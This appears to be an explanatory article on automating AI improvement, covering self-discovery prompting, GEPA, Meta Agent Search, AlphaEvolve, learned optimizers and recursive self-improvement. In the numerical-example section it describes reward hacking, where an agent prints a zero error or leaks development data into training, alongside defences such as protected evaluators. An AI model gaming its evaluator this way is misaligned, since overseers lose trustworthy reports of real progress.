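# Automating the improvement of AI systems with self-discovery methods and software-engineering agents

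## What parts of an AI system can be improved automatically

Automated improvement of AI systems means using AI to train models faster or to a lower error, find better instructions for them, or repair and extend the software that runs them. Researchers have long done this work by changing something, running an experiment and keeping the change if it helped. Self-discovery methods and software-engineering agents now do part of it. A self-discovery method lets a system find for itself a reasoning procedure, an algorithm or a training task that nobody specified in advance. A software-engineering agent reads a code repository (a project's stored code with its history, tests and configuration), edits it, runs it and delivers a working change. The two often overlap, since a newly discovered algorithm is usually code that something has to write and run.

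An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model, today a large language model, reads the results of each step and decides what to do next. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the code around the model that manages its prompts, tools, memory, search and checks.

### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the best-known account of the idea that machines could design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build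 the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Good offered no method, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the attempts to supply one. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules as code and rewrote them, but its user had to look through the output and remove the unproductive ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, made this criticism and later proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial.

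More practical results came from automated machine learning (AutoML), which searches over network architectures, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which people otherwise choose by hand) and whole training pipelines. In the neural architecture search that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published in 2017, one network proposes designs for other networks and learns from each design's accuracy. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that such methods are limited because they never change the part that produces the revisions.

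AutoML was also limited because it usually searched a fixed set of options that a person had written down beforehand. Language models have loosened this limit, since a model that writes code can propose any edit a programmer could and can read the error message when the edit fails. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite entire training programs, including data loading and low-level computation. Ren and colleagues argue that searching such a large space is feasible because a language model confines the search to changes that have some chance of working, whereas earlier self-modifying systems had to search through raw weights or something close to machine code.

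### The parts and what they pass on

Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. This pair describes a system in use, but a program can also try to improve the data, training algorithm and computers that produced the weights.

| Part | What it is | What a change passes on to the next system |
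|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside a model that training sets | Copies and further-trained versions inherit the change; a model trained from scratch does not |
| Prompts | The instructions that the model receives with a task | The text carries over at no cost, though wording that suits one model may not suit another |
| Harness | The code that manages prompts, tools, memory, search and checks | The code can run around a new model, with uncertain benefit |
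| Training data | The text, tasks and examples from which a model learns | Any later model can train on it |
| Training algorithm | The procedure, settings and architecture that turn data into weights | Every later training run can use it, if a gain on small models holds on large ones |
| Computing infrastructure | The chips, low-level code and scheduling that carry out the computation | Later runs inherit the saved time and money, and can spend them on more training |

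Changes to the scaffold are quicker, cheaper and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but less lasting. Many of the weight changes happen in post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text and teaches it, for instance, to follow instructions or use tools. Researchers have mostly chosen to change the scaffold. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 108 methods by which coding agents update themselves, and only 14 chiefly change the weights.

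The evidence that harness improvements transfer to other tasks and models is more mixed than the table might suggest. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a post by the developers of one such method, reports that harness edits alone raised a coding agent's score from 69.7 to 77.0 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and that the method generalised well to other tasks and models. However, *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison under matched budgets in which automatic harness improvement did not consistently beat simply giving the agent more computation per task, and the gains carried over only weakly to new tasks. The seven-point rise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agent would have scored with the same computation but no harness edits.

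A change to one part can also help improve another. In one run by Ning and colleagues, an agent noticed that attention, a core operation of the model, was using slow code, and switched it to a faster version. This freed up time within the run's fixed limit. Later proposals used that time to train the model on more text, and its score on language tasks rose.

### The loop

Whatever part they change, the methods share one loop: propose a change, run it, score it, then keep it or discard it. The part of the system that proposes changes is the improver. The evaluator is the program, model or person that scores a proposed change. If S is the current system and S′ the proposed one, the rule for a single round is

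S(next) = S′ if the evaluator's score meets the standard for acceptance, and S(next) = S otherwise.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that works on a training script. The agent forms a hypothesis, edits the script, runs it for a fixed number of minutes, and reads the score. It commits the edit to the repository if the score improved and rolls it back if the score fell. It then logs the hypothesis, the result and its reasoning, and starts again. The time limit caps the time spent on a bad idea and keeps the comparison fair, because no edit can improve the score merely by training for longer.

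Much of the practical detail concerns how to handle failure. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which applies the loop to medical models, the instructions tell the agent to kill any run that exceeds its time limit by more than ten minutes and treat it as a failure. The agent is to use its judgement about crashes and return to the previous version if the idea itself is broken. It must not pause to ask a human whether to continue.

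### An example with numbers

Suppose a script trains an image classifier in ten minutes. The researchers set aside 10,000 images for scoring edits during the search and another 10,000 that neither the agent nor the selection rule uses. They first run the unmodified script, and the resulting classifier mislabels 8.0% of the first set and 8.1% of the second. The agent then makes five attempts to improve the script.

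| Trial | Edit | Error on the first set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the learning rate | 7.4% | Keep |
| 2 | Stop cropping the training images at random | 8.9% | Discard |
| 3 | Double the width of the network | None: the run exceeds the memory | Discard |
| 4 | Widen the network by a quarter | 6.9% | Keep |
| 5 | Soften the training labels | 7.0% | Discard |

Trial 5 performs better than the original script but is not kept, because each edit is compared with the best version so far. Trial 3 fails outright, but its log entry leads to trial 4.

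The baseline, against which changes are compared, is the result of running the unmodified script under the same ten-minute budget. The development score, which guides or selects changes during the search, is the error on the first set of images, and it fell by 1.1 points. The held-out score comes from data that played no part in proposing or selecting the change. Here it is the error on the untouched images, which fell by only 0.8 points, to 7.3%. Some shrinkage of this kind is normal. Suppose that chance differences in which images landed in the first set give each edit's measured gain a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If an agent tries twenty edits that do nothing, the best-scoring one will on average look almost 0.4 points better than the baseline (the largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean). The loop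 will keep that edit, even though its expected gain on a fresh set of images is zero.

The agent could also get a good score more crudely, by changing the last line of the script to print an error of zero or by adding the development images to the training data. Both are reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. The usual precaution is to prevent the agent from tampering with the evaluator. Ning and colleagues timed runs from outside the script, used a protected program to read the scores, and audited edits for changes to the evaluator.

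In their full-scale experiments, agents worked on three public training scripts, and no human chose, edited or repaired a trial after the launch. Of 1,197 trials, the loop kept 45 (3.8%). Another 592 ran properly but did not beat the current best, and the rest ran into problems such as crashes, size limits and time limits. On the largest task, training a small language model under tight limits, 900 trials lowered the error measure (the number of bits used to encode each byte of text) from 1.0810 to 1.0722, or 0.81%. On a second language-model task, the score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244, a much larger relative gain of 39%, but the baseline comes from a single run. These are development scores, because the same measurements guided the search. Ning and colleagues describe the edits as combinations of known techniques.

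The agents' shared log of earlier attempts seems to help. Over 200 trials on the largest task, the error measure fell by 0.73% with the log and by 0.33% in a control run without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The third task shows how much the measured improvement depends on the baseline. The agents had to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as quickly as possible, and they cut the time to 25.15 seconds. Ning and colleagues claim a saving of 4.6%, because the original script took 26.36 seconds when they ran it under their own protocol. Compared with the script's published time of 27.3 seconds, the saving would have been nearly 8%, but more than two fifths of that would have had nothing to do with the agents.

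### Four things that are easily confused

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and object that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" group together fundamentally different ambitions. The training script can be used to distinguish four cases.

An AI agent can save a research team a great deal of time by writing the code for changes the researchers have already decided on. For example, when a researcher asks for softer labels, the agent adds the necessary lines and checks that the script still runs.

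If the researcher asks only for a lower error, the agent has to work out what to change. The five trials above work this way, as do AutoML and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms. Here the AI supplies the idea, and the result may be a better model. But apart from its log, the agent ends with the same weights and harness it started with. Zhou and colleagues therefore count AlphaEvolve's search as ordinary task solving, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes discovering a better program from changing the agent that discovers programs.

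A system changes itself when it makes a lasting edit to one of its own parts. For example, after the memory failure in trial 3, the agent might add a permanent rule to its harness to estimate memory use before every run. Zhou and colleagues call a coding agent "self-evolving" when an update meets four conditions: it alters a component of the agent, arises from the agent's own coding experience, is used in later work, and makes that work better than the agent would have managed without it. The second condition excludes an agent whose code changes every week because its developers keep rewriting it, although the two cases can look very similar from outside.

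Recursive self-improvement requires more, because the change must make the system better at producing further improvements. The memory rule may well help with the next training script without helping the agent find the next useful rule. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change that the system retains alters how the next improvement comes about. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation, and calls it recursive when the system applies those stages to its own update procedure. The direct way to check for a better improver is a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the results. Researchers seldom do this. *Auditing the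 Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 26 studies that claim a better improver and found the matched comparison in four.

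## Discovering a reasoning procedure or a prompt

In the narrowest kind of self-discovery, the system keeps the model's weights θ fixed in the pair A = (θ, Σ) and searches for better text to put in Σ, such as a plan for one type of problem or a fuller set of instructions. The same model can write this text and then follow it. Since the weights don't change, any gain must come from better use of the model's existing abilities or from facts in the new text.

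Researchers usually compare such methods with chain-of-thought prompting, which gives a model the same instruction for every problem, to write out its reasoning before it answers.

### Self-Discover

Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-DISCOVER*, argued that each type of task has its own underlying structure, and that a model can assemble a suitable procedure from ready-made parts. They supplied 39 reasoning modules, which are short pieces of general advice such as "Let's think step by step". The model also sees a few examples of the task without their answers. It then takes three steps, once for the whole task:

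- **SELECT:** the model picks the modules that look useful.
- **ADAPT:** it rewords them to fit the task.
- **IMPLEMENT:** it turns them into a list of named steps with blanks to fill in, following a human-written example for a different task.

Each step works on the output of the one before:

D_S = M(p_S, D, t)  
D_A = M(p_A, D_S, t)  
D_I = M(p_I, H, D_A, t)

Here M is the model, D the list of modules, t the examples, H the human-written structure, and p_S, p_A and p_I the instructions for the three steps. To solve a problem, the model receives the finished structure D_I with the problem and fills in the blanks.

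Suppose the task is a set of puzzles about objects in a row. In one puzzle, the red box is somewhere to the left of the blue box, the white box is immediately to the right of the blue box, and the green box is at the far right. Which of the four boxes is second from the left?

In SELECT, the model might keep the modules on breaking a problem into parts, thinking step by step and thinking critically, and drop those on stakeholders and experiments. In ADAPT, "break the problem into parts" becomes "use the clues that fix a position first, then those that link two objects", "think step by step" becomes "list the arrangements that remain", and "think critically" becomes "test the finished row against every clue". IMPLEMENT produces the left-hand column below, and the model fills in the right-hand column when it solves the puzzle.

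| Step in the structure | What the model fills in |
|---|---|
| Positions that a clue fixes | Green is fourth |
| Objects that a clue links | Blue and white are first and second, or second and third |
| Arrangements that remain | Red needs a place to the left of blue, so the row is red, blue, white, green |
| Test against every clue | All three hold |
| Answer | Blue |

The left-hand column serves every puzzle of this type, so the model writes it only once.

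Zhou and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2-L. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks, GPT-4 averaged 81% with Self-Discover and 75% with chain of thought. On Thinking for Doing, where the model must infer what people in a story believe and choose an action accordingly, its score rose from 52% to 85%. On 200 problems from the MATH benchmark, it rose only from 71% to 73%. PaLM 2-L gained 7, 29 and 8.5 points on the same three benchmarks. Within BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4 did better with Self-Discover on 14 tasks and better with chain of thought on six. It gained 29 points on questions about sports but lost 22 on multi-step arithmetic.

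Self-Discover needs one model call per problem, plus three per task. One alternative samples ten chains of thought per problem and takes the most common answer, which requires ten calls. Another applies each module separately and takes a vote, which requires 40. Zhou and colleagues compared the three methods on two tasks and found Self-Discover the most accurate, so they claim it uses 10 to 40 times less computation. However, that ratio is based on the number of calls, and Self-Discover's prompts and outputs are longer than those of chain of thought, which also needs only one call per problem.

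### Models trained to reason

GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L are old models. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that write long chains of reasoning without being asked, so a method that supplies a plan may improve their results less.

In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) retested the method on LLaMA-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large. When the models wrote their plans as ordinary prose instead of using the fill-in-the-blanks format, accuracy on MATH rose from 63.5% to 75.5% for LLaMA and from 67.5% to 76.5% for Mistral. But neither model was trained specifically to reason, and the experiment had no chain-of-thought baseline.

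The evidence on reasoning models therefore comes from related techniques. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested five prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions and found that each added roughly four to five points when models ran without a reasoning budget. Switching reasoning on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that chain of thought and a more elaborate prompt helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but harmed GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benefit was already shrinking for some earlier models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that, in code generation, chain of thought did little for GPT-4o or made it worse, while Qwen2.5 still gained substantially from explicit prompting. Self-Discover probably adds less to current models than it did to GPT-4,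 and it could well make some of them worse.

### Evolving prompts with GEPA

Self-Discover writes its structure without using any answers or scores, so a bad structure stays in use. When Zhou and colleagues checked the 200 MATH problems by hand, they found 25 faulty structures. One was a plan for counting the numbers up to 2005 that are multiples of 3 or 4 but not of 12. It added the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 4, then subtracted the number of multiples of 12 only once, although the sum counts each of them twice.

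Prompt evolution adds an evaluator. It keeps a pool of prompts, makes altered copies and uses scores to decide which to develop further. In GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, a language model makes the alterations after reading what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the goal as finding the prompts Π that maximise the expected score on new tasks, with weights Θ fixed and at most B rollouts:

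Π* = arg max E[μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m)], subject to rollouts ≤ B.

A rollout is one run of the system Φ on a task x, followed by scoring. The metric μ compares the output with the reference information m, such as a correct answer or a set of tests.

GEPA starts each round with a prompt from the pool and three training examples. It runs the system on the examples with that prompt and records the system's reasoning, its score and any feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. A model reads this record and the current prompt, then writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same three examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set.

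In one test, a system answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, and GEPA improves the prompt for the second search. The original prompt was a one-line request for a query. The evaluator's comments listed the articles the system had still not found. After several rounds, the prompt included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

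GEPA chooses which prompt to develop next by comparing results on each validation example, rather than just average scores. Suppose that prompt A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only example 4, and prompt C solves 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A solves both of those examples and one more. It keeps B, the only prompt that solves example 4. It then picks a prompt at random in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best, so A has a three-in-four chance and B one in four. B may contain a useful idea that the search would lose if it considered only averages. In a test on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, against 6.1 when the search always developed the prompt with the best average.

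Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
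| IFBench (precise instructions about the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

On held-out data, GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five tasks and lower on one, AIME-2025. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so GRPO's six-point lead amounts to about two of them. The claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over the full searches, GRPO used between 3.4 and 13 times as many rollouts as GEPA.

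The comparison favours GEPA because it uses the evaluator's comments, while GRPO uses only the score, so the two methods differ in the information they receive as well as in what they change. GRPO's budget was also modest, since reinforcement learning projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The results support trying GEPA first when only a few runs are practical and failures come with explanations, but they do not establish that better prompts can replace training.

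Later results are mixed. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a single GEPA run raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from rules about answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned near-misses into matches. Format also mattered when Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that lower the score. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey and the Nile into the instructions. It reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving its answer.

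*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to search for a prompt that would make a model endorse people's actions about as often as human respondents do. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had not found a prompt better than the original. The score recorded only whether the model's verdict matched a person's, which may have given the reflecting model too little information to improve the prompt.

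It is also unclear how well the prompts work on other models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B still raised GPT-4.1 mini's scores by 9.0 points on average, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 mini itself. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts evolved on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than hand-written chain-of-thought prompts when run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on both algebra and science questions.

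GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation, which helps select prompts but gives the reflecting model no information for improving them. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cut the number of full validations from 30 to 20 and searched several branches at once, and its variants scored highest on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) also updated the model's weights, using reinforcement learning to train the model under the prompts as they evolved. On a hard mathematics test, the combination scored 45.1%, compared with 38.8% for reinforcement learning alone, and it also beat prompt evolution alone.

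### From prompts to whole agent designs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) searched over the code that defines an agent, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its calls to the model. It searched over code because a better prompt cannot add a second opinion, a calculator or a round of checking to a system that has none. Since code can express any agent design, the search space in principle contains all of them.

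Meta Agent Search uses a "meta agent" to program other agents. The meta agent reads an archive that initially holds known designs, such as chain of thought and a debate between models. It then describes a new idea, writes it as a function and revises it twice to make sure it is new. The program scores the new agent on validation data, with up to five attempts to fix errors, and adds it to the archive with its score. Weak designs stay in the archive because later designs may borrow from them. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined several kinds of feedback that had first appeared separately in the fifth, eleventh and twelfth rounds.

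GPT-4 was the meta agent, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran the designs. On held-out mathematics questions, the best design the meta agent found scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best human design and 30.6% for a method that optimised only the prompt. On reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4, 65.8 and 69.1 respectively. The gains on graduate-level science questions were small enough that they could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge those questions require, which rearranging calls to the model cannot supply.

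The archive was probably not responsible for these gains. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) repeated the search on four datasets and varied which earlier designs the meta agent could read. When it could read all of them, the selected agents averaged 52.2 on held-out questions. When it could read only the seven starting designs, they averaged 55.9, and when it could read only the seven best designs so far, they averaged 55.2. Each figure averages three runs, and the best starting design scored 49.0.

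The agents that the search found also cost more per question than the human designs. If the search costs C₀, each question costs c and the agent answers a fraction a of them correctly, then the cost per correct answer over n questions is

(C₀ + nc) / (na).

As n grows, C₀ matters less and the cost approaches c/a. The search can therefore pay for itself only if c/a is lower than for the human design. On two of the four datasets, the search paid for itself after about 15,000 questions. On the other two, it never would. This calculation does not include any extra value for accuracy, so a user who especially needs to avoid errors might still prefer the discovered agent.

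The meta agent never changes during the search. As future work, Hu and colleagues propose applying the method to the meta agent too, which would be a step towards agents that edit their own harness.

### A structure used once

On the MATH problems, Zhou, Pujara and colleagues had the model write a new structure for every problem. If the program discards a structure after the model uses it, the answer may be better, but the system has not improved, because nothing is kept for later work.

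A system that can write such structures is better than one that cannot, but the improvement is the Self-Discover procedure, which researchers designed and added to the harness.

Gunasekara and Ratnayake provide some evidence that storing a reasoning structure can help with later problems. On their reconstruction of Thinking for Doing, LLaMA scored 100% with one stored structure for the whole task and 73% when it wrote a new structure in the same format for each problem. Showing it five other examples before it wrote each structure did not help. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the problems vary more, the two approaches scored within two points of each other.

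GEPA can also run directly on the tasks a user wants solved. Agrawal and colleagues used it to write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a chip's computations. Kernels written by GPT-4o with repeated attempts at each one used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. GEPA's search raised this to 30.52%. One prompt saved from the search reached 26.85% on its own, so a later system could get most of the gain by reusing that prompt. It is unknown whether the prompt would help with new kernels, because it was scored on the same tasks used to develop it.

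## Discovering algorithms by searching over programs

Program search edits code directly, whereas GEPA improved kernels by improving the prompt from which a model wrote them. A language model proposes edits to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and good versions become the starting points for the next round of edits. Meta Agent Search does this for programs that define agents, but the method suits any program that a computer can score. The result is ordinary code, which usually runs without the model that wrote it.

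The forerunner was Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Among other things, it found larger cap sets (sets of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents its successor and compares the two systems.

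| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that it edits | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Choice of model | Small models; larger ones did not help | The strongest available; better ones helped |
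| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, their results and background material |

### How the search works

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function h that turns a program's output into one or more numbers, where higher is better. The starting program can be crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps:

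1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from their code and scores, the instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or papers.
3. Ask a language model for edits. Each edit gives the exact lines to replace and the new lines.
4. Apply the edits to the parent to get a child program.
5. Run the child and score it with h.
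6. Store the child and its scores in the database.

In one example, the parent is a script that trains an image classifier to 86.2% accuracy. The model suggests increasing the number of network blocks from three to six and switching to an optimizer that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

The main difficulty is choosing the parent, the program to edit next. The loop in the first section always edited the best version so far. If every small change to that version makes it worse, the search stops making progress, even if a quite different program would eventually do better. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a population of programs, and Novikov and colleagues say its database draws on two older techniques for keeping that population varied.

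The first technique, the island model, splits the population into groups that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange programs, so one early success cannot take over the whole population. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into categories by traits other than their score and keeps the best program in each category. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. If two long programs score 80 and 78 and a short one scores 70, a search that kept the top two would drop the short one. MAP-Elites would keep the programs that score 80 and 70, because each is the best of its length. GEPA similarly keeps a prompt that is the only one to solve a particular example.

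Scoring a program can take up to about 100 hours of computation, so AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first and give the harder ones only to programs that pass. It also uses two models, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces fewer but better ones. Novikov and colleagues tested the design on two mathematical problems by removing parts of it. Results got worse when the model always edited the initial program instead of evolved ones, and when the prompt left out the background material.

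### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which needs 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 4³ = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7² = 49. Other methods that need fewer than 49 existed before AlphaEvolve's, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices as Strassen's can.

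AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than the methods themselves. The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached, rounding each method's coefficients to integers or half-integers to make sure the method was exact. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve added noise and new loss terms to the program and changed its optimizer. This approach improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes.

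Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems that involve finding an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny, such as fitting 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

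People still did much of the work. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to state them. The user also normally supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, and this can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method also does not work where a program cannot score the results, as in much of laboratory science.

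Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, though the comparison did not control for budget.

### Savings in Google's data centres and in training Gemini

Google's data centres assign incoming jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of processor time while it still has free memory, or the reverse, wastes what is left. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the available machines for each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule it found is

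score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to a machine with a high score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c = m, so the rule favours machines whose free resources come in the proportions the job needs. For example, take a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 64 GB free has m = 0.125 and scores −4.875. It has more room, but the job would leave it with 2 cores and 56 GB, and much of that memory might then go unused.

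Novikov and colleagues developed the rule on a simulator and tested it on recent workloads the search had not used. After Google deployed it everywhere, it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is unusually good evidence for a discovered algorithm because the gain held up both on unseen workloads and in use.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

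These two figures give a rough idea of how much of the training time the kernel takes. If it now needs 23% less time and takes a share f of training, then

0.23f = 0.01, so f ≈ 4.3%.

If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, its time falls by 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7%, and f ≈ 5.3%. Either way, the kernel took about a twentieth of the original training time, allowing for the rounding in the 1%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore shorten the original training run by only about 5%.

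Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, so a cheaper Gemini run can help produce a better AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say this feedback loop takes months. The more immediate benefit may be saved engineering time, because the search took days and replaced months of work by specialists.

In other tests, AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel 32% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips, but the usual design software independently found the same simplification.

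Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), a company post, reports that engineers now use the system regularly in designing the next TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The payments company Klarna, an outside customer, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The post does not describe the tests behind these figures, so they are weaker evidence than the scheduling result.

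### Discovering the learning rule itself

With a faster kernel, the same training takes less time. Researchers have also searched for better learning rules, which determine how a model changes in response to its errors.

Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), searched for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They used random edits to code instead of a language model. The search began from AdamW, a standard optimizer, and scored variants on small training tasks. Because a rule that wins on small tasks can fail on large ones, they then tested promising candidates on bigger tasks and stripped out unneeded code. The result was Lion:

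u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)  
θ ← θ − η(u + λθ)  
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here θ is the weights, g the current gradient, m a running average of past gradients and η the learning rate. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade, and λ sets how strongly the rule shrinks the weights. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so a weight whose averaged gradient is 0.003 moves as far as one whose averaged gradient is 2, apart from the shrinkage. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

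Lion, a new three-line update rule, raised the accuracy of image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark by up to 2% and cut the computation for one kind of initial training by up to a factor of five. On language models it did about as well as Adam or somewhat better. Its advantage depends on the task, and in some settings the gain was small or not statistically significant.

Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose loss functions for training a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. Let ρ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this training. A standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a constant. After seeing the scores of earlier proposals, GPT-4 arrived at a blend:

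loss = (1 − w) log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + w e^(−βρ)

The weight w = 1/(1 + e^(−βρ/τ)) rises from 0 to 1 as ρ increases, and the constant τ sets how sharply it rises. The loss is close to DPO when the model has moved towards the wrong answer and close to an exponential when it has moved towards the right one. Both of these losses were already known, but the formula combines them in a new way. The combined loss also worked well on tasks that were not used in the search.

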